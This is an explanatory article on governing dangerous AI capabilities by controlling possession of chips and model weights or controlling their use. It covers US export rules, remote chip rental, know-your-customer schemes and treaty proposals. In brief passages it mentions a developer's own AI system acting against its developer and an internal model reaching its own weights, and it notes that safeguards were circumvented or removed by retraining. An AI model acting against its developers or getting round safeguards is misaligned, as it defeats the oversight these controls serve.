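# Controlling possession or controlling use of dangerous AI capabilities

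## What controlling possession and controlling use mean

Governments and AI companies can limit dangerous AI capabilities, such as skilled help with cyberattacks or weapons design, in two broad ways. They can restrict who holds the trained models and the specialised chips that run them. Or they can let people use models and chips that someone else holds, provided that users identify themselves and the holder can measure, record, limit or stop what they do. Many rules combine the two approaches, and US policy has moved between them several times since 2025.

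US law has restricted Chinese firms' possession of advanced Nvidia chips but not their remote use of them. The US government does not let Nvidia sell its advanced Blackwell chips to China, so INF Tech, a Chinese firm, may not buy them. According to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, a post on a vendor's blog, INF Tech instead rented about 2,300 of them through a data centre in Indonesia. This broke no US law. In August 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) described renting the chips by the hour in Thailand or Malaysia as still legal for Chinese firms, while smugglers of the same chips faced prosecution.

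The gap came from an old reading of the word "export". The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, advised in 2009 that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity over a network. It repeated the advice in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau did not narrow the gap until November 2026.

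### Possession, access and use

Someone possesses a chip or a model if they hold it and can run it without anyone's permission. Access is the ability to send work to a chip or a model that someone else holds, and remote access is access over a network. Use is the work itself, such as a month of computing or a question asked of a chatbot. Someone who has access but not possession can use the chip or model only as long as its holder allows it.

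Statistics on AI hardware distinguish possession from use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much computing power the leading AI developers use, separately from how much they own. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) places about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15% in China, but notes that a supercomputer's location does not establish who uses it, because many are available through cloud services.

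A possession control limits who may own or hold AI chips or model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. A use control lets people work with chips or models under certain conditions. Each type of control can apply to chips or to models, which gives four cases.

Export law deals most directly with the possession of chips. The United States requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

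Holding weights is different because a file is easy to copy. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model and alter it. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone may download, while others keep their weights private. The United States created an export classification for some model weights in January 2025, never enforced it, and removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Whether weights stay private therefore depends mainly on the developer.

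The current US rule on the use of chips dates from November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips, wherever they are, if their holder knows they will serve a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

The last case is the use of a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers and which people use through a website or programming interface without receiving the weights. The provider normally sets the terms of use. In June 2026, however, the US Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the newest models of the AI company Anthropic. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reported that officials had found ways around the models' safeguards. The order departed from the bureau's long-held position that letting foreigners use software on a US server was not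 an export if they could not download it. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026) described the order as "unprecedented". The department lifted it on 30 June.

### Training a model and running it

Developers train a model by running a program that works through vast amounts of data and adjusts the model's weights to improve its performance. Afterwards the developer, or anyone else with the weights, can run the model to answer questions and carry out tasks, which engineers call inference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes training as the most computing-intensive part of development. A single answer takes far less computing, but a provider runs many copies of a model at once, so the total is large.

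Training and running AI models use the same kinds of chip, so a rule on chips affects both, while a rule on one model affects only that model. The limiting factor differs, though. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) explains that processing speed usually limits training, while the speed at which a chip moves data in and out of its memory usually limits running.

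| What the rule controls | Training a new model | Running a model | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding chips | Yes | Yes | Chips rented from others |
| Holding weights | No | Yes, for that model | Models from other developers |
| Using rented chips | Yes | Yes | Chips the user owns |
| Using a hosted model | Only where a user trains another model on its answers | Yes, for that model | Open-weight models |

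The exception in the last row is distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Sastry and colleagues favour controlling chips because they are physical objects that a seller can withhold, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share. This argument is strongest for dangers that require a lot of computing, and some may not. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicted how proteins fold better than any human could. Its training took fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 needed. A chip rule strict enough to stop a dangerous model trained with so little computing would also stop many harmless ones.

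### Measuring computing power

Rules on chips need a unit of measurement, and two are common. The H100-equivalent expresses computing capacity as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

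US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's listed speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on (Tom's Hardware, *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*). An H100 performs a little under 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. This agrees with *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025), which equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s.

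The November 2026 rule on rented computing applies when the chips' combined TPP exceeds 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells would be about three times the threshold even if each counted as only one H100, and a Blackwell is considerably more powerful. Other thresholds apply to individual chips. In its explainer on the 2023 update to the chip rules, the Georgetown research centre CSET suggests that officials lowered one of these from 4,800 to 1,600 TPP because they feared Chinese companies would train large models on larger numbers of weaker chips.

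Neither unit fully measures a chip's capability. The H200, the H100's successor, has the same processing power and so the same TPP, but its larger, faster memory makes it better at running models. A regulator who looked only at TPP would miss this improvement.

### Three strengths of use control

Use controls differ in how much the holder of the chips or the model learns about the user. The mildest form is identification. A know-your-customer check, which banks have had to do for decades, requires a provider to establish who a customer is and who owns it. The check can stop a listed company from renting under its own name and, with more effort, through a subsidiary. Heim and colleagues argue that the requirement would place almost no privacy burden on consumers if it covered only direct buyers of large amounts of computing.

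Metering goes further by recording how much computing a customer uses and when, but none of the content. Data-centre operators already have most of this information, including how many chips of which type a customer uses, at what times, and how much internet traffic passes through the cluster. Heim and colleagues point out that this information helps to distinguish training a model from running one. A cluster that serves a model to the public constantly exchanges data with the internet, whereas one used for training typically reads data stored on site.

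If a customer keeps a thousand chips busy for three months with hardly any outside traffic, the operator can reasonably guess that the customer is training a large model. But the operator cannot tell from the usage data whether the model will be used to design drugs or guide missiles.

To find that out, somebody has to look at the work. Content logging records what users send to a model and what it returns. This is technically simple for the provider of a hosted model, since every question already passes through its computers. An operator that only rents out chips usually sees neither the customer's data nor its model, and would have to demand access to both.

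Lawmakers sometimes require checks that are too weak to establish what they want to know. The November 2026 rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that pick products for online shoppers. An operator cannot tell from a customer's name whether the customer is running a recommender system or training a language model, so the exemption relies on the customer's word unless the operator also has some evidence about the work.

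### A chip sale with conditions on use

The distinction between controlling possession and controlling use is least clear in a rule on the sale of Nvidia's H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips below a TPP of 21,000. It also set a limit on memory bandwidth, which partly addresses the weakness of TPP described above. A Chinese buyer who receives the licensed chips possesses them, and on that basis the rule is a possession control.

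But the licence depends heavily on what happens after delivery, including who holds model weights and how the chips and models are used. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military use or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. It must also describe how the buyer will check its customers, and list the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. If the buyer rents the chips out, neither it nor its customers may pass weights trained on them to users not disclosed in the application, unless the bureau agrees.

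These conditions may be hard to enforce. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, judges it nearly impossible to verify who uses the chips in China or for what. Exporters cannot confirm that the chips stay where they should, or make Chinese cloud companies screen their customers. If IAPS is right, the conditions on use are only promises, and the bureau can do little to punish a breach except refuse the next shipment.

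It is more useful to distinguish the controls by who can act when a promise is broken. Nobody else can switch off chips that a buyer keeps in its own building, but if the chips stay with a company that rents them out and that the law can reach, that company can end the rental the same day. By that standard, the H200 licence is a possession control with use conditions attached. The November 2026 rule is closer to a use control, although it too is legally a licence on chips, probably because, as Stanciuc notes, the bureau built its powers around the movement of physical goods.

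### Whom the controls must stop, and how to judge them

A control that works against one kind of actor may do nothing against another. US export rules are aimed mainly at rival states and cite weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. A state can run smuggling networks, steal weights and build its own chip industry, and it can wait for these efforts to succeed. Companies mostly want computing at a good price and will often take a legal route if one exists, but not always. In 2026, a White House official accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of obtaining banned Nvidia chips illegally and of accessing such chips remotely through a party in Thailand.

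Criminal groups and individuals are unlikely to assemble thousands of chips, and they do not need to if an account with a hosted model or a downloaded open-weight model is enough for their purposes. The remaining actor is a developer's own AI system that acts against the developer's intentions. Because it already runs on the developer's chips, rules about who may buy chips cannot stop it, and any protection has to come from limits and records inside the company.

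Every control on any of these actors can be judged by how people evade it, how hard it is to check, and how much it intrudes on privacy. Possession controls fail when someone diverts a controlled item from its permitted holder or purpose to a forbidden one. Use controls fail when people give false identities, split orders to stay below a threshold, or copy a model's capabilities through distillation. Inspectors can count chips in a building far more easily than they can judge the purpose of millions of conversations. Possession controls also generally intrude less on privacy, since a chip count exposes little about anybody, while content logs can expose a great deal.

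The last test is whether a mistake can be undone. A wrongful refusal is usually reversible. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted less than three weeks before the Commerce Department withdrew it, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Wrongful permissions vary much more in how far they can be reversed. A provider can close an account at once, though the user keeps any answers already received. A chip sold in error stays useful for years; the Institute for Progress estimates that developers have used recent generations to train leading models for roughly four years. Weights do not wear out, and the developer cannot get them back once strangers have copied them.

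## The case for controlling possession

A government that lets the wrong group buy AI chips or copy model weights loses most of its influence over what happens next. Supporters of possession controls therefore want to decide who may have chips and weights before anyone gets them. They give four reasons. Regulators can find, count and withhold AI chips, partly because so few firms make them. It is hard to see what a holder does with chips or weights. Nobody can recall weights once others have copied them. And a rule about possession doesn't require officials to judge the holder's purpose.

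### Finding, withholding and counting chips

A large AI data centre is difficult to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before counting cooling and networking, so its owner needs building permits and a large power supply. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class, probably above 100 megawatts each, existed in 2023. They concede that a state could build one underground, though nobody had yet demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer.

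Chips have a property that Sastry and colleagues call excludability. Sellers can withhold them, and whoever holds a chip can disconnect other people from it. Published ideas are not excludable. The US government, for example, tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Chips are also easy to count, and regulators can compare their speeds and memory sizes, whereas nobody has a good measure of a researcher's talent.

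The supply chain makes possession easier to control. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest patterns on those chips, and only the Dutch company ASML builds these machines. They took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A government can therefore influence the whole market through a handful of companies.

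Sastry and colleagues compare computing power on these four properties with the other ingredients of AI and with the finished model:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
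| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The last row points to a problem with controlling weights the way governments control chips. Few companies can train a leading model, but the trained model is a file that is easy to hide.

These properties do not by themselves favour possession controls over use controls. Whoever holds a chip can exclude others from it, whether the holder is a cloud company renting out computing or a weapons laboratory. Sastry and colleagues argue for governing computing power in general, and one policy they discuss would require cloud providers to report large training runs. The case for controlling possession in particular depends on what happens once someone beyond a regulator's reach has the chips or weights.

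### Why supporters do not rely on supervising use

Satellite photographs can show a data centre but not the models inside it. Sastry and colleagues note that a regulator could learn about the models only if the owner monitored the computers and reported on them. An owner with something to hide has no reason to report honestly.

Running a stolen or downloaded model is even harder to notice than training one, because a single copy may need only a few dozen chips. Sastry and colleagues expect any sensible regime to include rules on deployment, but they doubt that such rules alone could prevent the worst harms. They point to the difficulty of finding every copy and to the great damage that a small deployment can do. A user who obtains the design of a new pathogen from a model can pass that design to anyone. A model that a company runs only for its staff may have access to the company's code and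 even to the model's own weights.

Copying makes matters worse because it is permanent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. By its count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit by mid-2025, and had published the weights of many. The paper considers it infeasible to stop people from using those models, so the treaty would instead prohibit anyone from retraining an existing model with more than 10²³ operations, since a large retraining run still needs many chips.

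The remaining premise is that officials can judge hardware more easily than they can judge what a model will be able to do or how it will be used. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AI systems by their capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict these before training, so they use computing power as "an available proxy". Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, make a similar choice because tests for dangerous capabilities can miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for. An official who applies a flat export ban needs even less information, only the chip's specifications and the location of the buyer's headquarters, regardless of what the buyer plans to build.

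Only simple rules have this advantage. Once a government makes exceptions for good purposes, as the United States has done, someone has to decide which purposes are good and whether the buyer is telling the truth.

### Three targets: China, terrorists and everyone

The best-known possession controls are the US restrictions on chip exports to China. According to Morrison Foerster, their long-term aim is to limit Chinese companies' ability to obtain the computing power for leading AI models, both military and civilian. Supporters in Washington want to preserve the American lead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the new rule on rented computing brings remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments.

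In a strategy published in 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that governments guard advanced chips as they guard enriched uranium, to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. Sellers would apply for a licence that identified the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Buyers with a good record could earn exemptions if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and would supervise the disposal of broken ones so that nobody could resell them.

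The three authors do not expect AI companies to keep their weights from a superpower's spies. Security that strong could take years to build and would drive away foreign researchers that US companies depend on. They worry more about public release, which would make the weights permanently available to terrorists, and they propose an international ban on releasing models with the skills of an expert virologist. They would also urge China to secure its own chips, reasoning that neither country gains if a terrorist group acquires them. Their strategy also controls use, through identity checks on the users of hosted models, so that a virologist with a legitimate need could use capabilities that the provider withholds from anonymous customers.

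Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to stop everyone, including the United States, from building an AI far more capable than humans. Under their proposed agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that registers and monitors every cluster of connected chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would reach the threshold. Each member would have 120 days to find the clusters on its territory and place them in declared facilities. It would report the chips' location, type and number, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. Nobody could move registered chips without 14 days' notice and the coalition's approval.

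The drafters chose 16 as the threshold by working out how much training a group could do with unregistered chips. Running at half their theoretical speed with 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would take a week to reach 10²² operations, above which the agreement requires approval and monitoring, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the outright ban begins. A lower threshold would leave less room for cheating but would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think authorities could easily find sites with 100,000 chips and could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

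Owners could keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and in private hands, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely. Export controls would deny the chips altogether to countries outside the coalition. The agreement would therefore strictly control possession for outsiders, but for members it would mainly control use, relying on a register of the chips they hold. The register comes first because inspectors need to know where chips are before they can check how they are used.

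Al Ramiah and colleagues propose building the control into the hardware, with chips that have a fixed limit on the computing they can do or that stop working unless an authority renews their licence. They aim to make dangerous training "not only illegal but logistically and technically infeasible", although they acknowledge that some of these mechanisms need more research.

Better algorithms weaken all chip thresholds over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years to remain as strict. Their agreement therefore also bans some AI research, which is much harder to police than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed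 about half of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100s. No known method could find every cluster that small. Some of this research would still eventually need more chips, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones.

### How a US chip licence works

An exporter first classifies the product. Advanced AI chips fall under number 3A090 on the US control list, and computers containing them fall under 4A090. The exporter then checks the destination, the buyer, where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered and the intended use. If any of these triggers a licence requirement, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which consults other departments and decides under a published policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of refusal or case-by-case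 review. The bureau can attach conditions to any licence it grants.

The obligation continues after delivery. A buyer in Malaysia needs US permission to send the chips on to China, and can also need it to transfer them to a new holder inside Malaysia. US law also applies to many chips that have never been in the United States, because their makers used American technology or equipment. Without this extension the controls would achieve little, since most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan.

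The bureau also has chip manufacturers do some of the checking that customs officers would otherwise have to do, since there are far fewer companies to watch at that point in the supply chain. A factory that makes advanced processors for a designer the US government has not approved must presume that the processors are controlled data-centre chips unless it can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule reduced the ways it can do so.

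### US chip controls since October 2022

The first broad controls, in October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China if its TPP, a measure of processing performance, was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which it sold legally in China. They kept the processing speed of its leading chips but had slower connections.

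In October 2023 the bureau dropped the test of connection speed, which brought both chips under control. It added a test of processing power relative to the chip's area and extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries through which chips might reach China. Nvidia again designed a chip to fit the rules, the H20. Its TPP was only about 2,400, but its large, fast memory made it good at running models. Manufacturers can easily design around limits on specifications for the same reason that officials can easily check them.

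In January 2025, just before it left office, the Biden administration tried a worldwide system, the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers. About 18 close allies would have faced few restrictions, most other countries would have faced limits on the computing power they could import, and China and other arms-embargoed countries would have remained almost entirely shut out. Companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

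Policy on China changed several times in the following year. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration stopped exports of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In January 2026 the bureau began to consider licences for the H200 case by case, under the conditions on use described in the previous section. The H200 has almost seven times the H20's TPP. Nvidia had to send the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

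Case-by-case review gave officials more discretion. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, had pushed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Kessler told a House committee in July that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

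The November 2026 rule formally removed most of the January 2025 system and restored the earlier licence requirements for groups of countries. It also extended these requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. The changes closed off much of the legal supply of chips to places where Chinese companies had been renting them.

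That same week, on 17 November, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company would no longer sell H200s in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) noted that the company still had US approval. Jensen Huang, who had opposed giving up the Chinese market, had resigned as chief executive the week before, but he returned after 11 days. By 1 December he faced questions in Congress about export controls, among other matters, according to *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026). The licensing route for H200s was still open in early December, but the only company that makes them had said it would not use it. Huang's return makes it less certain how long that decision will last.

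### The export classification for model weights

The same January 2025 rule created an export classification for model weights, numbered 4E091. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a scale that hardly any developer had then reached. A company would have needed a licence to send the covered weights to most countries. The rule exempted models with published weights, which made sense because a licence cannot control files that strangers have already downloaded.

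No company ever had to comply, because the government abandoned the rule days before its main requirements were due to apply. The bureau deleted the classification in November 2026, which ended the licence requirement for weights. Morrison Foerster points out that the bureau kept the worldwide reach of its rules on foreign-made chips, so it retained an important power over hardware.

The ratings by Sastry and colleagues suggest one reason 4E091 had so little support. Customs officers can inspect a shipment of chips, but they have no comparable way to detect a file leaving the country. A licence requirement would not have stopped thieves either. It might still have affected a law-abiding company that wanted to place its best model in a foreign data centre, and US export law now has no special classification for that case.

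### Harmless uses

Most AI chips are used for harmless purposes, so a rule that ignores purpose also withholds them from harmless users. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates by Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business that 80% to 90% of AI computing was used to run models, much of it for everyday services such as search engines and virtual assistants. A ban on selling advanced chips to Chinese companies, for example, affects online shops as well as military contractors.

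Supporters reply in part that the rules can exempt small users. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing, and the threshold of 16 H100s in the draft treaty would spare nearly all private individuals. These exemptions would not help a harmless business that needs thousands of chips. Scher and colleagues would let such a business keep running existing models in a monitored facility, and they would make exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But inspectors would then have to establish what the chips are doing, and the rule would lose the simplicity that was one of the main reasons for controlling possession.

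Sastry and colleagues also recommend restricting computing power only where a danger is serious enough to justify acting before anyone has done harm. A risk of engineered pandemics would meet this sensible standard much more easily than a wish to stay ahead of another country's software industry. US policy, which Morrison Foerster describes as aimed at civilian as well as military models, is therefore harder to justify by this standard than a rule directed at terrorists would be.

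### Chinese substitutes

Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Chinese companies that cannot buy American chips may buy Chinese ones, and the revenue could help Chinese manufacturers catch up. The United States would then lose both the sales and its ability to withhold anything important. Sastry and colleagues themselves list such decoupling among the risks of controlling chips.

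Events in 2026 support only part of this argument. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that domestic chips were already taking over the Chinese market when China admitted its first H200s in August, for ByteDance and Tencent. But after Washington had agreed to the sales, the Chinese government insisted on approving the imports case by case. Most of each company's allowance, which James puts at up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Permission to sell American chips was evidently not enough to make China depend on them. The earlier US controls may be why Beijing became so determined to replace American chips, though, and nobody can observe how China's chip industry would have grown without those controls.

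US controls also cover the equipment for making advanced chips, which makes it harder for Chinese manufacturers to meet the extra demand. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether good substitutes will arrive before the most dangerous capabilities do. If the substitutes are ten years away and the capabilities are three, a ban may be worthwhile even if it brings the substitutes forward by a year or two. The US will have given up a market for very little benefit if the substitutes arrive first.

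The strength of the objection also depends on whom the controls are meant to stop. A terrorist group cannot respond to a ban by building a chip industry, so the objection applies much less to the strategy of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang than to US policy towards China. Scher and colleagues deal with the problem by making China a founding member of their proposed coalition, which would monitor AI chip production in Chinese factories as well as everyone else's.

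## The case for controlling use

Supporters of use controls want to give access to the harmless customers whom a possession rule turns away. Under a use control, an online shop and a weapons laboratory could both apply to use chips or models that someone else holds, and the holder would refuse or stop only the weapons laboratory.

Chips and models have no fixed purpose. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, compared AI to the electric motor, which can drive a blender or the machinery in a bioweapons laboratory. No one can tell from a motor's horsepower which of these it will drive. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) warns that a limit on computing power could catch climate models, which also need a lot of it.

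The harm comes from what people do with the chips. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) argues that a few advanced chips would add little to what China already has. It warns that somebody could gather many such chips for one large project, possibly a military one, and that a seller has no way to see this happening. A single answer from a model, however, may be enough to do serious harm, so a control on models has to work before or during use.

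A provider can also adjust access in ways that a seller cannot. It can rent out a thousand chips for a month and then decide whether to continue. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) lists measures short of closing an account, such as stopping one task, reducing the number of chips or holding back some of the work until a regulator approves it. But a customer who trains a model on rented chips can usually download the weights, so ending the rental afterwards does not take the model away. Withdrawing access is therefore most useful before training ends, or against a customer who needs chips continuously to run a model for the public.

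Finally, a company that keeps the chips and bills customers for using them has records of that use, which a manufacturer doesn't have for chips it has shipped.

### Selling chips and renting them

Heim and Egan wrote their paper in December 2023 as advice to the Bureau of Industry and Security, when US rules placed no restriction on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. They compared shipped chips with rented computing on four points:

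| What a government may want to control | Chips shipped to a buyer | Computing rented from a provider |
|---|---|---|
| Country | First destination only | Yes, if the provider checks its users well enough |
| End user | First buyer only | Possible, through repeated identity checks |
| End use | No control after the sale | Possible, because the provider sees how much computing each customer uses |
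| Adjustment over time | None after export | High, because the provider can restrict or end access at any time |

On the first point, selling chips and renting them out differ less in law than in practice. US export rules continue to apply to a chip after its first sale, and Heim and Egan acknowledge that a government can punish an illegal resale if it finds out. The exporter, however, cannot prevent one. A cloud provider can refuse a whole country, but only if it knows where its customers really are, and they can connect through another country or rent through a subsidiary there. Renting still has an advantage, because the provider can check again who and where a customer is whenever that customer asks for more chips.

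The comparison is least convincing on end use, because usage data do not reveal a project's purpose. Heim and Egan treat very large projects as the most dangerous. This is reasonable for general-purpose models but misses small specialised ones, including some that could help with chemical weapons.

The clearest advantage of renting is that access can be adjusted over time. Heim and Egan relied on this when they advised against a general ban on renting to China. They argued that Washington could keep watch, block only companies already under sanctions, and cut off others if a serious danger appeared. They feared that a ban would push Chinese customers towards less regulated providers and encourage China to develop its own chips. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) later made a similar case against selling Nvidia's H20, arguing that a sale gives up leverage.

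But the US government was slow to use this leverage. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which they used remotely. It suggested that US officials had not considered remote access an imminent threat. By the time the bureau acted in November 2026, both companies already had the models.

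Heim and Egan's comparison could also change if manufacturers build controls into the chips, because a seller would then have some of a provider's ability to limit use after delivery.

### The 2023 know-your-customer proposal

Two months earlier, the same two researchers had proposed that the United States require large computing providers to check their customers, as banks do. Their paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), limited this proposed requirement to customers who used about as much computing as it took to train GPT-4, then among the most capable models. In December they endorsed a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which President Biden had just adopted for reporting large training runs.

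Very few customers would have reached the earlier rule's threshold. Heim and Egan calculate that a developer would need at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days, costing at least $350 million. A cluster of 760 H100s, roughly the size at which the November 2026 rule applies, would take more than ten years to perform as many operations. The later rule therefore covers much smaller projects, though only for Chinese companies.

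Under the proposal, a provider would convert each customer's chip-hours into operations and keep a running total. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold without having passed the identity check, the provider would end that customer's access.

For the check, a company might have to supply:

- proof of incorporation, its registered address and its tax number
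- the names of its directors, senior managers and board members
- the name, date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number of everyone who controls it or owns at least a quarter of it
- a general description of what it wants the computing for, and details of anyone to whom it will sublet

The provider would compare these details with government registries and then watch for changes. For example, a customer might claim to be running a finished model while its usage looked like training.

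Most of this information would stay with the provider, which would report only customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Possible warning signs include being on a US sanctions list, funding from an unclear source, directors affiliated with research institutions in a country of concern, and a request for far more computing power than leading models normally need. The government could then order the provider to pause or end the service. In their later paper, Heim and Egan added that providers should tell the government every six months how much computing power customers in each region had contracted for.

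Egan and Heim expected customers to try the tricks that people use on banks. US banks must report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some people split their money into smaller amounts. An AI developer could similarly divide a project among several cloud companies. Egan and Heim suggest that providers compare their customer lists with a cryptographic method that reveals only the names the lists share, although competition law might limit this. A developer could also hide behind a shell company, so the proposal asks for the owners' names.

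Banking also shows that such a duty achieves little without penalties. US banks largely neglected their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports rose sharply. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that both the Trump and Biden administrations have proposed know-your-customer rules for cloud computing, but that cloud providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers in June 2026.

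### Structured access to models

Developers can control how their models are used through structured access, which Toby Shevlane described in *Structured access* (2022). The developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model only through "controlled, arm's length interactions". For example, a developer could refuse anonymous users' questions about making viruses more infectious, but answer some of these questions for a vaccine laboratory whose identity it has verified. If the laboratory misused the answers, the developer could close its account.

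Shevlane argues that the developer has to restrict what people can use the model for and prevent them from altering or reverse-engineering it to get round the restrictions. Restrictions do not last long without this protection. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that retraining removes the safeguards inside a model, but that checks a provider runs separately can survive.

A contract that restricts how a model is used gives its developer less control than keeping the weights private. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found 127 different restrictions in the policies of 30 developers, but describes such policies as hard to enforce. It adds that strict enforcement can keep out researchers and prevent beneficial uses. The provider of a hosted model can look for violations and block the people responsible. A later section covers how well providers do this. A developer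 that has published its weights can sue a user who breaks the contract, but will rarely know who the user is.

### Laws on harmful applications

Ng and Matt Perault, who writes on policy for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), also want governments to regulate the use of AI. They want the law to regulate products and punish harmful conduct while leaving the underlying technology alone, whereas Heim, Egan and Shevlane want whoever holds the chips or models to supervise access to them.

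In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) points out that the law punishes people who attack others with hammers but does not regulate how companies make hammers. Likewise, US law held websites and their users responsible for what they did, without regulating the protocols that carry web pages and email. Perault is mainly concerned that small companies cannot afford the lawyers and engineers they would need to comply with rules on building models. Ng would regulate medical devices, lending software and self-driving cars, with stricter rules for products that reach more people. But Ng rejects using computing thresholds to identify dangerous models, and Egan and Heim's proposal depends on such a threshold.

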